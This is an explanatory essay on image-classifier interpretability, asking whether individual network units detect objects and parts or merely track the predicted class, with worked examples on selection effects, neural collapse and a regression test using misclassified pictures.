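# Do Network Units Detect Objects and Parts, or Follow the Class the Network Predicts?

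## Objects, parts, labels and predictions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "bird", "van" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on labelled pictures rather than from a programmer. A network contains thousands of small components called units, and each unit puts out a number or a map of numbers for every picture. Some units give their highest values to pictures that clearly have something in common, such as all showing birds, so researchers have described these units as detectors of birds, heads or wheels. But a unit might instead follow the class that the network is about to predict, and the two kinds of unit look the same as long as the predictions are correct.

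### How a classifier arrives at a class

The classic design is the convolutional neural network. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) describes it as a sequence of layers, each applying up to four operations to the previous layer's output. Convolution slides a small learned filter across the input and computes a value at every position. A nonlinearity then transforms these values, usually by replacing negative ones with zero. Pooling condenses neighbouring values into one, and normalisation rescales the result. Across the whole image, a single filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter met the pattern it responds to. A filter and its map together count as one unit.

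Much of the early work used AlexNet. In the version that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used for *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the first convolutional layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 values, and the fifth has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Two further layers of 4,096 units follow, and each of their units outputs a single number. In deeper layers, a larger area of the picture can affect each value. For a value in the last pooling layer, this area is in theory 195 pixels wide. When Zhou and colleagues covered small patches of the picture one at a time and recorded where the activation changed, they found that the area that mattered was only about 70 pixels wide.

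The final layer has one unit per class. Each computes a class score, which is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, and the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The true label is the class that the dataset assigns to the picture, and it can be wrong. Labels affect the network only during training, when the training procedure adjusts the filters to bring predictions closer to the labels. After training, the network receives only pixels, so the true label of a test picture cannot affect a unit's activation. The prediction cannot affect a unit in an earlier layer either, because the class scores are computed later. Saying that a unit "follows" the label or the prediction therefore describes a pattern across many pictures.

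Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the picture into squares and compute a list of numbers for each square. Those numbers are also units, and the same questions apply to them.

### Four readings of one unit

Suppose that a unit in a late layer activates most strongly on pictures of birds. Researchers usually name such a unit by finding the pictures in a large set that activate it most and looking at what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues, for example, showed human raters the 60 strongest pictures for each unit, cropped to the active region, and asked for the common theme. The raters would presumably write "bird" for this unit, but at least four explanations of its activations would fit the same pictures.

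The simplest account is that the unit is an object-level unit that responds when a bird is present, whether the bird is seen from the front or the side, perched or in flight. It might instead be a part-level unit that detects bird heads, since nearly every good photograph of a bird includes the head.

A third possibility is that the unit detects a discriminative patch, a region that helps the network separate birds from other classes but need not match anything with a name. Zhou and colleagues point out that the named parts of a face (mouth, eyes, nose) are functional parts, and that the parts that matter for recognition may be different. Results from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues make the patch explanation plausible for an AlexNet trained to locate objects. They set the map of each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and recorded how far a class's score fell.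 On average, only 9 filters made a marked difference to any given class. Human annotators matched 40% of these influential filters to a nameable part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% of the influential filters responded consistently to something else, mostly a piece of a part or several parts together, and for 18% the annotators found no common theme.

Finally, the unit may follow the prediction "bird", activating strongly whenever the network predicts that class, whatever the picture shows. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, reported a unit that looked like a bird-head detector on ordinary photographs but fired on altered pictures of other objects that the network classified as birds. They concluded that units respond to objects and parts only as discriminative patches tied to an output class. That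 wording merges the patch account with the prediction account. It is better to keep them apart, because a patch is in the pixels and can be missing from a picture that the network still classifies as a bird because of other units.

The accounts make different predictions when the network misclassifies an image, such as when it predicts "van" for a photograph of a bird or "bird" for a photograph of a van.

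| What the unit does | Bird, prediction "bird" | Van, prediction "van" | Bird, prediction "van" | Van, prediction "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects birds | High | Low | High | Low |
| Detects bird heads | High if the head is in view | Low | High if the head is in view | Low |
| Detects a discriminative patch | High if the patch is there | Usually low | High if the patch is there | High if the van has the patch |
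| Follows the prediction "bird" | High | Low | Low | High |

Errors are useful because a bird detector and a prediction follower give opposite answers on both kinds. Testing the other two accounts requires more information than the pair of classes. To recognise a head detector, a tester has to know which birds have their heads behind a branch. To tell a patch detector from a prediction follower, the tester needs pictures that contain the patch but get another prediction, or pictures that get the prediction "bird" without the patch. Such pictures are hard to pick out when nobody can describe the patch in words. "High" and "low" are also simplifications, because real units give graded values. A unit may respond strongly to birds in general and even more strongly to the birds that the network recognises.

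### Why correct predictions leave the question open

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat a unit as a function f(x) that turns a picture x into an activation, and a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in x. Naming the unit then means searching a list of concepts for the one whose function is most similar to f over a set of test pictures, by some measure such as accuracy or correlation.

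The concepts "the true label is bird" and "the predicted class is bird" have the same value on every correctly classified picture. Any measure of similarity must then give both concepts the same score, so adding more correctly classified pictures can't help determine whether a unit follows the label or the prediction. Such pictures can still help distinguish a bird detector from a head detector, because the network may well recognise a bird whose head is out of view.

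Adding the network's errors back in may not help much if they are rare. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them birds. The network recognises 950 of the birds, misses 50, and predicts "bird" for 50 pictures of other things. A unit that only follows the prediction will be high on 1,000 pictures, 95% of which show birds, and will agree with the true label on 99% of the whole set. By most standards it would be an excellent bird detector, and the only evidence against calling it one is in the 100 pictures the network got wrong. In general, when both the unit and the concepts take only the values yes and no, the unit's accuracy against the label and its accuracy against the prediction can differ by at most the share of pictures on which label and prediction disagree about "bird".

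The search is also limited to the concepts on its list. Yan and colleagues describe the concepts in this literature as short human-readable descriptions, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather". Such a list ordinarily includes "bird" but not "the network predicts bird", so the search cannot return the second description, however well it fits.

Errors on ordinary photographs bring problems of their own. Dong and colleagues note that such errors tend to be mild: a network confuses a tabby cat with a tiger cat far more readily than with a school bus. When a classifier takes one species of bird for another, a unit that detects birds and a unit that follows bird predictions should both be active. (A unit supposed to detect one particular species could learn something from that error.)

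Drastic misclassifications often have a visible cause. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which annotators saw misclassified pictures, without being told the true or the predicted class, next to a visualisation of the most active feature for each of the two. They judged the predicted class's feature to be present in about 70% of the pictures, and 60% of the time they found it a better match than the true class's feature. Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023), in *Deephys*, give an example from a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches. It classified a drawing of a brain coral as "wool", and the units most active on the drawing were ones whose strongest photographs look like wool. These units may have been following the prediction or detecting a yarn-like texture, since brain coral is covered in winding ridges and a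 line drawing of it looks rather like yarn. Similarly, if a network classifies a picture of a van as "bird", the units' activations are evidence for or against either explanation only after someone has checked whether the picture contains something bird-like, including an actual bird on the roof.

### Whether single units carry meaning at all

All four accounts assume that it makes sense to interpret a single unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) rejected this assumption in an influential early paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after comparing single units with random directions. A direction is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. The top pictures for a unit are those that activate it most, and the top pictures for a direction are those with the highest weighted sum of activations. On handwritten digits and on AlexNet, the top pictures for random directions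 appeared to have as much in common with one another as the top pictures for single units did. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that most of the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units, but they based this on visual inspection of short rows of pictures.

Later work nonetheless reported units that detect objects. To test this, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and counted how many distinct labelled concepts matched at least one unit. They then applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them, and counted again. The number fell by 80%. The rotation destroys no information, since a network that first undoes it will compute the same outputs as before. The single units in that layer therefore matched more of the labelled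 concepts than random directions did. The likely reason is that the activation function acts on each unit separately. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the test on a later network, ResNet-50, and found that rotation reduced interpretability in the normal version but not in a version without the activation function.

This result does not show that single units are the best thing to study, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Much recent work instead looks for better directions in a layer's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that randomly chosen features of this kind in a language model were significantly more interpretable than randomly chosen units. The question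 is unsettled for images. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the standard measures of these features' interpretability do not correlate with one another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a larger group, as a hypothesis to test, which seems sensible.

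However, the choice between units and directions matters little for labels and predictions. Like a unit, a direction has pictures that activate it most strongly, and if they all show birds, every row of the table above applies to it too. Neither the rows of top pictures nor the rotation test separated the network's correct predictions from its errors.

### What an explanation by named units conveys

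People name units largely to explain decisions. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) ranks a classifier's units by their weight in a class's score, and explains "lakeland terrier" by units that detect dog faces and body fur. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) finds that, in a scene classifier, the four units whose removal most harms recognition of "ski resort" match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

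An explanation of this kind is informative to the extent that the units' names remain accurate when the network is wrong. If a unit really detects bird heads, a reader told that "the network predicted bird because its bird-head unit was active" learns something about the picture and can check it by looking for the head. If the unit follows the prediction, the explanation means only that the network predicted "bird" because it was already on its way to predicting "bird". The reader will be most misled when the network is wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed, because the unit will also be active on a van misclassified as a bird and will appear to confirm that the picture contains a bird head.

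Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model that reads chest X-rays predicts pneumonia. The explanation points to a unit named "lung opacity", but the unit responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. The explanation might look sound for most of that hospital's patients. A clinician who relied on it for a patient with clear lungs could treat a disease the patient does not have.

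## Why even a true part detector follows the prediction

Even a unit that responds only to bird heads will, on average, be more active on pictures the network classifies as "bird" than on pictures it classifies as something else. The network uses the unit's activation to compute the prediction, so grouping pictures by prediction also partly groups them by activation. This remains true when all the pictures have the same true label, because the label plays no part in the computation. Strong activation on pictures misclassified as "bird" therefore does not by itself show that the unit fails to detect bird heads.

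### The label acts only through the picture

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) write the last-layer activations, those just before the class scores, as a function h(x) of the picture x alone. Correcting a wrong label in a test set therefore does not change these activations.

Across many pictures, a unit's response can still be strongly related to the label, because pictures with the same label tend to show similar things. Pictures labelled "bird" mostly show heads, beaks and feathers, and the unit may respond to one of these. But the response can be related to the label only because of what the pictures show.

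Training pictures are a partial exception, because their labels, including any wrong ones, may have influenced how the network responds to those pictures.

The prediction also depends only on the picture, but the network computes it partly from the activations of last-layer units. Changing one of these activations changes the class scores, and a large enough change can alter the prediction, but no change can alter the label.

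### How a prediction selects its pictures

Written out, the score for a class c is

S(c) = w(c,1)·h₁(x) + w(c,2)·h₂(x) + … + b(c),

where h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the activations of the last-layer units, w(c,1) is the weight of unit 1 for class c, and b(c) is a constant. In the networks of *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, each hₖ(x) is the sum of a unit's activation map over all positions and the constants are zero. For "bird" to beat a single rival such as "van", the sum of [w(bird,k) − w(van,k)]·hₖ(x) over all units k, plus the difference between the two constants, must be positive.

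The pictures with the prediction "bird" are therefore the ones on which this sum came out high, and it usually came out high because units with a larger weight for "bird" than for the rivals were very active. This is the selection effect. (A positive weight for "bird" is not quite enough. If the unit's weight for "van" is larger still, its activity counts against "bird" whenever "van" is the main rival.)

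Exams work the same way. Even among students who know the subject equally well, those who pass score higher on question 3, on average, than those who fail, because that question counts toward the total. This difference doesn't show that question 3 measures passing rather than knowledge.

In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a photograph of a building labeled "dome" shows how one set of activations can support several classes. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, the researchers multiplied every unit's map by its weight for that class and added up the results. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of the building, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. If "palace" had received the highest score, the prediction would have been wrong, but the units supporting it would have been responding to a façade that was in the picture.

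Many errors are probably of this kind. One of the networks in the same work gave the wrong class the highest score on 35.0% of the validation pictures, but the true class was missing from its top five on only 13.2%. So in about 62% of the errors, the true class was still among the top five of 1,000, which suggests that the activations supported it as well.

The effect can also distort tests of an explanation. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) explains a class with crops of pictures that represent the main features the network uses to predict it. To test an explanation, the researchers combined the crops into a new picture and checked whether the network predicted the class. It did so in 94.1% of cases with crops chosen at the last convolutional layer. However, the crops could come from pictures that already had that prediction, which may have raised the success rate.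 The researchers therefore repeated the test using only crops from pictures with other predictions. For ResNet-50, the test then succeeded for 71.0% of the 1,000 classes at the last convolutional layer and for 30.0% at an earlier one. For most classes, then, patches that lead the network towards the class also occur in pictures with other predictions, at least judging by the last convolutional layer.

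### Three detectors and two classes

An example shows how large the selection effect can be. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using three units, each of which detects a different part, such as pointed ears. Each part is visible in 80% of cat pictures and 20% of dog pictures, independently of the other two parts. Each detector always outputs 1 when its part is visible and 0 when it is not. The network predicts "cat" when at least two detectors output 1.

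All three detectors fire on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the cats, and exactly two fire on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The network therefore recognises 89.6% of the cats and misclassifies the other 10.4% as dogs. By symmetry, it recognises 89.6% of the dogs and misclassifies 10.4% as cats.

The ear detector fires on 80% of the cats. When it does, the prediction is "cat" unless both other detectors are silent, which has a probability of 0.2² = 0.04. So the detector fires and the prediction is "cat" on 0.8 × 0.96 = 76.8% of all cats, and it fires and the prediction is "dog" on 0.8 × 0.04 = 3.2%. It fires on 20% of the dogs, and the prediction is then "cat" if at least one other detector fires, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So it fires with the prediction "cat" on 0.2 × 0.36 = 7.2% of all dogs and with the prediction "dog" on 0.2 × 0.64 = 12.8%. Dividing each share by the size of its group gives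 the detector's mean response in that group.

| Picture and prediction | Share of all pictures of that animal | Share on which the ear detector also fires | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, prediction "cat" | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.86 |
| Dog, prediction "cat" | 10.4% | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| Cat, prediction "dog" | 10.4% | 3.2% | 0.31 |
| Dog, prediction "dog" | 89.6% | 12.8% | 0.14 |

Among pictures with the same label, the detector's mean response is 0.55 higher when the network predicts "cat" than when it predicts "dog" (0.86 versus 0.31 for cats, and 0.69 versus 0.14 for dogs). Among pictures with the same prediction, the mean response is only 0.16 higher when the label is "cat" than when it is "dog". The detector is more than twice as active on dogs misclassified as cats as on cats misclassified as dogs. A tester who had only these four means would probably report that the unit follows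 the prediction, and that would be a correct description of the numbers. The detector agrees with the prediction on 84% of pictures and with the label on 80%.

The detector's response matches the presence of pointed ears in 100% of pictures. It is always 1 when the ears are visible and 0 when they are not, whatever the label and the prediction. The shifts with label and prediction both disappear once the part's presence is fixed, because they came only from how often the ears were visible in each of the four combinations of label and prediction. Cats misclassified as dogs are mostly cats whose ears cannot be seen, and dogs misclassified as cats are mostly dogs with pointed ears.

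Following the prediction is therefore not, by itself, evidence for or against a unit detecting a part. A unit that detects an unnamed discriminative patch with the same frequencies would produce the same table.

The size of the shifts also depends on how many units contribute to the prediction. If the network had only the ear detector, the unit and the prediction would be identical, and with the prediction fixed the label would make no difference. With nine such detectors and a majority of five, the prediction shifts the response by 0.38 and the label shifts it by 0.23. The ear detector is the same unit in all three networks, so how the two shifts compare depends as much on the rest of the network as on the unit.

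### Detectors that make mistakes

Real detectors miss some parts and fire on some pictures that lack them. Suppose each part is visible in 87.5% of cats and 12.5% of dogs, and each detector is right 90% of the time, whether or not its part is there. Suppose also that the detectors make their mistakes independently. Each still fires on 80% of cats and 20% of dogs, so the four values in the table stay the same. But comparing only pictures that have the part, or only pictures that lack it, no longer removes the effect of the prediction.

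Among cats with visible ears, the ear detector now fires on 93% of those the network classifies as cats and on only 50% of those it classifies as dogs. Among dogs without pointed ears, it fires on 7% of those classified as dogs and on 50% of those classified as cats. Grouping pictures by prediction also groups the detector's mistakes, because a dog on which the detector wrongly fires is more likely to be misclassified as a cat. A tester who saw the unit fire on half of the misclassified dogs without pointed ears might well reject it as an ear detector, even though it is wrong on only 10% of all pictures.

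A remaining shift is therefore evidence against a part detector only if it is larger than the unit's ordinary error rate would produce. The tester can estimate that rate from all the pictures, most of which the network classifies correctly.

Another way to reduce the selection is to look at pictures whose prediction does not depend on the unit being tested. In the example, if both of the other detectors fire on a dog, the network predicts "cat" whether or not the ear detector fires. The ear detector fires on 20% of these dogs, the same rate as for all dogs. Real units are seldom this independent. Several may respond to the same ears, and blur may weaken many of them at once, so some of the association will usually remain.

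### Why the effect should grow towards the output

The selection effect should be weak in early layers. A unit that responds to an edge or a colour influences the class scores only through many later operations and together with thousands of other units, so the prediction contains little information about its activation. A last-layer unit contributes to the scores directly. Later units also combine the outputs of earlier ones. Suppose the cat network had another unit that fires whenever at least two of the three detectors fire. Its output would be 1 on every picture the network predicts as "cat" and 0 on every other picture, although its only inputs are part detectors.

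Training can push the last layer a long way in this direction. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering seven datasets and three designs, and continued long after the networks had reached almost perfect accuracy on the training pictures. They described four changes in the last layer, which they called neural collapse:

- The activations for training pictures of the same class gather around their average, the class mean, so that variation within a class becomes negligible.
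- The class means move towards equal distances from their common centre and equal angles from one another, with the angles as large as possible. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
- The weights for each class become proportional to that class's mean, measured from the common centre.
- The network's prediction comes to agree with a simple rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's activations.

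The third change matters for the selection effect. If the weights are proportional to the centred class means, a unit has a positive weight for "bird" exactly when its average activation on birds is higher than its average across all classes. The units that look like bird detectors when ranked by class selectivity are then the same units that raise the score for "bird". Grouping pictures by prediction therefore selects them by the activations of the units a tester is likely to choose.

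If the collapse were complete, a last-layer unit would have one fixed value per class, so its activation would contain no information about ears or muzzles beyond what the class implies. Part detectors in earlier layers could still contribute to that value, but a test on the last layer could not reveal them.

Earlier layers can collapse too, though usually less than later ones, so tests of units in those layers may also be affected. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits. The last of these layers collapsed earliest and most, and the first collapsed least, though they describe the experiment as preliminary. Parker and Onal (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in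 most hidden layers across a range of designs and datasets, usually more in deeper layers. But almost all of the reduction in within-class variation took place in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means grew consistently with depth.

### How complete the collapse is

The first change above concerns training pictures, which are of little use for separating the label from the prediction because the network makes almost no errors on them by that stage, so test pictures matter more. Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways test pictures could collapse. In strong test collapse, the network would map every test picture to the mean of its correct class, which is unrealistic because the network would then be as accurate as any classifier could be. In weak test collapse, the network would map every test picture to one of a few fixed points, one per class, but not necessarily the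 one for the correct class. The last layer would then carry only the predicted class, and every unit in it would follow only the prediction.

They measured both kinds of collapse for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and found neither. Variation among training pictures fell towards zero, but variation among test pictures did not. They also measured the strong version across five datasets and several network designs, and variation among test pictures did not become negligible in any setting. Last-layer activations on new pictures therefore contain more information than the prediction.

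Even on training pictures, the last layer can keep distinctions that the network doesn't need for its predictions. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes networks trained on merged classes, for example with airplanes and dogs sharing one label. Long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set, the distances between the original classes still reflected both the training labels and the pictures themselves. Complete collapse would have placed airplanes and dogs at the same point.

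The collapse may hardly occur on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Papyan and colleagues included it among their datasets and saw within-class variation fall during training. But *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variation remains substantial on large, difficult datasets such as ImageNet. It is greater for the classes that networks recognise poorly. ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 16% on its worst class to 100% on its best. Errors pooled over all classes will therefore come disproportionately from classes whose activations vary widely, which is a good reason to compare right and wrong predictions within a class.

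### Where misclassified pictures land

Papyan and colleagues also applied the nearest-mean rule to test pictures and found that it disagreed with the network less and less as training went on. When the two agree on a misclassified test picture, that picture must lie nearer to the mean of the predicted class than to the mean of the true class. Distance adds up the differences over all units, so the last layer as a whole must resemble the predicted class more. Individual units can depart from this pattern, but the nearest-mean rule already implies that last-layer units mostly follow the prediction on errors.

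*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied ImageNet pictures degraded by noise or artificial snow. It measured the distance between each picture's activations and each class's weights, after scaling both to length 1. Misclassified pictures were much closer to the weights of the predicted class than to those of the true class, and the gap widened as the degradation became more severe. However, they were not as close to their predicted class as correctly classified pictures were to theirs. The first finding is partly guaranteed, since the network chooses the class whose weights best match the activations. The second is not guaranteed, and it means that the activations for a typical error resemble those for a weak example of the predicted class. Similarly, in the three-detector example, the ear detector's mean response is 0.69 on dogs misclassified as cats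 and 0.86 on cats that the network recognises.

Deliberate alterations move a picture's activations further. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 training pictures and grouped them by predicted class. Each group's average activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary mean of that class, although their lengths varied. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The altered pictures' activations did not shift this way in early layers. Assigning each picture to the nearest class mean in an early layer gave the true class for about 40% of them, even though the full network misclassified them all. The true class could thus be partly recovered from early activations but no longer from late ones, as one would expect if the prediction's influence grows with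 depth.

All of this can happen in a network that has not learned to collapse. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) used DINOv3, a large network trained on pictures without class labels. They computed the mean activations for each ImageNet class and assigned each picture to the class whose mean was closest in direction to the picture's activations. This classifier was right 85.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when they randomly rotated the deviations of each class's pictures from their mean, which kept the amount of scatter the same but destroyed its alignment with the class means.

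The errors therefore came from pictures that were closer to a rival class than is typical for their own class. The rival was usually one of a few related classes. On such pictures, any unit that is typically more active for the rival tends to be more active than usual, so it appears to follow the prediction. Yet DINOv3's units cannot have learned to follow this classifier, because it did not exist until after training.

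## Comparing responses on right and wrong predictions

A unit that detects bird heads and a unit that follows the prediction "bird" are both more active when the network predicts "bird". To tell them apart, a tester has to measure how much a unit's response changes with the prediction and how much it changes with the label, then check how much of each change remains after controlling for what each picture shows.

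### Sorting pictures into four groups

The test starts with one unit and two classes, such as birds and vans. The pictures should come from outside the training set, because the test needs wrong predictions. The tester runs them through the network, keeps those whose label and predicted class are both in the pair, and sorts them into four groups: birds predicted as birds, vans predicted as vans, birds predicted as vans, and vans predicted as birds.

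If the unit outputs a map, the tester also has to reduce each map to one number. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing units across classes, describes four ways: the average, the maximum, the sum of all values above a threshold, and the square root of the sum of squares. The maximum seems best for a small part such as a head, because the average would be much higher for a close-up than for a distant bird. The tester should choose one before looking at the errors.

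The mean activations in the four groups allow two kinds of comparison. Pictures with the same label but different predictions reveal how much the response changes with the prediction, and pictures with the same prediction but different labels reveal how much it changes with the label. Linear regression estimates both at once, by finding the values of a, b and c for which

activation = a + b·L + c·P

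fits the pictures most closely. L is 1 for pictures labelled "bird" and 0 for those labelled "van", and P is 1 for the prediction "bird" and 0 for "van". A unit that responds to birds whatever the network predicts has a large b and a c near zero, and a unit that only follows the prediction has the reverse. Most real units probably fall in between, like the ear detector in the three-detector example, for which b is 0.16 and c is 0.55. The equation assumes that the label makes the same difference under both predictions. The tester can check this by adding a term d·L·P and seeing whether d is close to zero.

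If the data include only correctly classified pictures, L and P are equal for every picture, so the regression cannot separate b from c. Gale and colleagues (2020), for instance, recorded responses only to correctly classified pictures when they tested supposed object detectors.

Grouping by prediction alone does not work either. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, computed how often each unit's activation exceeded 0.5 for each predicted class. They flagged pairs of classes with similar results across all units as easily confused, and on average they were right about 72.6% of the flagged pairs. This suited their purpose of testing networks on unlabeled pictures. But their figure for "bird" combines correctly classified birds with everything the network misclassified as a bird, so it cannot show whether a unit follows the object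 or the prediction.

A tester can also start from a unit and count the true labels and the network's predictions for the inputs that activate it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for features in a text classifier and highlights where the counts differ from those for the whole dataset. One feature was associated with science and technology articles that the classifier misclassified as business articles.

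### Adding the part and repeating by layer

To test for part-level meaning, the tester needs to know which pictures show the part. Annotators can record this without seeing the prediction or the unit's activation. The regression then becomes

activation = a + b·L + c·P + v·V,

where V is 1 if the head is visible and 0 if it is not. For a perfect head detector, b and c fall to zero and v accounts for the whole response. If b stays large, the unit probably responds to something else about birds, such as feathers.

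If c stays large, the unit may follow the prediction, but there are other explanations to rule out. One is the detector's ordinary mistakes, which correlate with the prediction even in a good detector. Annotators' mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose they overlook one head in ten, mostly small ones. The unit responds to some of these heads, and the network is more likely to predict "bird" when it does, so part of the head's effect is attributed to the prediction in the regression. A yes-or-no V also has the same value for a head that fills the frame and one in the far distance. Recording the size and sharpness of the part should reduce this problem.

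The tester can then repeat the regression in other layers. A unit in one layer has no exact counterpart in the next, so the tester has to compare sets of units picked by the same rule in each layer. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation makes the results comparable. If the effect of the prediction is mainly a selection effect, c should be small in early layers and grow towards the output. A large c in an early layer would suggest that something in the pictures, such as blur or an unusual background, affects both the unit and the prediction.

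### How many errors the test needs

Accurate networks make few errors, and these are spread over many pairs of classes. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on 5,000 pictures from ten classes, and it misclassified 163. There are 90 ways to mistake one of ten classes for another, so each kind of mistake would average fewer than two pictures. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so a network with 75% accuracy misclassifies an average of 12 or 13 per class, and these may be spread over almost as many wrong classes.

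It helps to pool the classes by setting P to 1 for the prediction "bird" and 0 for any other prediction, and replacing a and b·L with a separate constant for each true class. The estimate of c then comes only from comparing pictures with the same label, whichever label that is.

Small samples also bias the conclusion, because the prediction's effect is often larger than the label's and so easier to detect. At the response rates in the three-detector example, and with plenty of correctly classified pictures, about six misclassified cats would be enough to detect the effect of the prediction, while detecting the effect of the label would take about 60 misclassified dogs. (Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.) A tester with ten errors of each kind would probably detect only the effect of the prediction and might conclude that the unit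 doesn't respond to what the picture shows.

A report should therefore give a range for b and c as well as a best estimate. The tester can get this range with the bootstrap, by resampling each of the four groups with replacement, rerunning the regression, repeating both steps a few thousand times, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. If the network makes only a handful of errors, even this range is unreliable, and showing the individual activations is better.

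The tester should choose the unit on one set of pictures and test it on another. In a layer of 512 units, about 26 would appear to shift with the prediction at the 5% level even if none really did, and the unit with the largest apparent shift would be one of them. *Prophecy* (2025) shows what can happen with too many candidates. It used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, to tell cars from trucks, and searched one layer for rules that would identify each of the four groups from a few activations. The layer had 263,168 activations, and the search used only about 350 pictures. Every rule was always right on those pictures. On new pictures, the rule for misclassified cars was right about one of the five it picked out, and the rule for misclassified trucks was right about three of seven.

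### What natural errors have shown so far

As of October 2026, no large published study seems to have sorted a network's natural errors into the four groups and reported the activations of many single units. Most of the direct evidence is individual examples, and most of these lack at least one of the groups.

Sarkar and colleagues examined a sketch of a brain coral that a ResNet-18 misclassified as wool. They ranked the network's last-layer units by dividing each unit's activation by its highest activation on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The result was similar to that for a soccer ball misclassified as a honeycomb, where the top three units were ones that normally respond to honeycombs. But since the prediction depends directly on these activations, the ranking would probably look the same whether the units detect a texture or follow the prediction. It would be more informative to measure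 the same units on sketches of brain coral that the network classified correctly. If their activations were almost as high there, the units would be responding to the coral's ridges.

Sarkar and colleagues also averaged activations over all the errors between two classes. Units 320, 97 and 64 were the most active when the network mistook mazes for doormats, and units 120, 300 and 320 were the most active when it mistook doormats for mazes. Unit 320 is in both groups, so it cannot simply follow either the label or the prediction. It may detect a pattern that mazes and doormats share.

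Their clearest example comes from a small network they trained on handwritten digits, with a different colour for each number. They then swapped the colours. Before the swap, two units responded most strongly to pink fives. Afterwards, one still responded to the shape of the five, while the other responded to pink on whichever digit now had that colour. If the network mistook a pink zero for a five, the second unit would seem to follow the prediction, although it was responding to the colour in the picture.

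Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, used named units to explain an error. They took a ResNet-152 trained to recognise scenes and trained a simple classifier on its activations to recognise human actions. The classifier predicted "cutting vegetables" for a picture of gardening, and they attributed this to a false alarm in a table unit, which responded to the ground. The unit had not learned to follow that prediction, because the action classifier was trained after the ResNet.

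But the way they selected the unit weakens the example. They ranked units by activation times weight for the predicted class, so any unit at the top of the list had to support the error. To show where a unit responded, they marked the top 0.2 of its map for that one picture, which highlights some region even if the unit is hardly active. They had named the units using a much stricter threshold, which only 0.5% of a unit's values exceeded across a whole dataset. It would be useful to know whether the unit's response to the ground passed that threshold.

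Kamada and Ichimura (2016), in *Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network*, compared all four groups layer by layer, for cats and dogs. A deep belief network is an older design whose layers first learn one at a time, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. Theirs had five layers, and they counted a unit as firing when its probability of being on exceeded 0.6. Cats that the network recognised and cats that it took for dogs fired the same units in the lower layers, but different units from about the third layer up. In the top layer, the cats it took for dogs produced the same pattern as the dogs it recognised. Responses therefore matched the label in the early layers and the prediction in the late ones, as expected from the selection effect.

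This is only weak evidence for other networks. Kamada and Ichimura present the paths as four diagrams without saying how many pictures each one represents. At most four units in the third layer fired for any picture. They also used the errors to write six rules for blocking particular signals, which raised accuracy from 92.4% to 98.6%. But they measured this improvement on the same test pictures they had used to trace the errors, so some of it may not carry over to new pictures.

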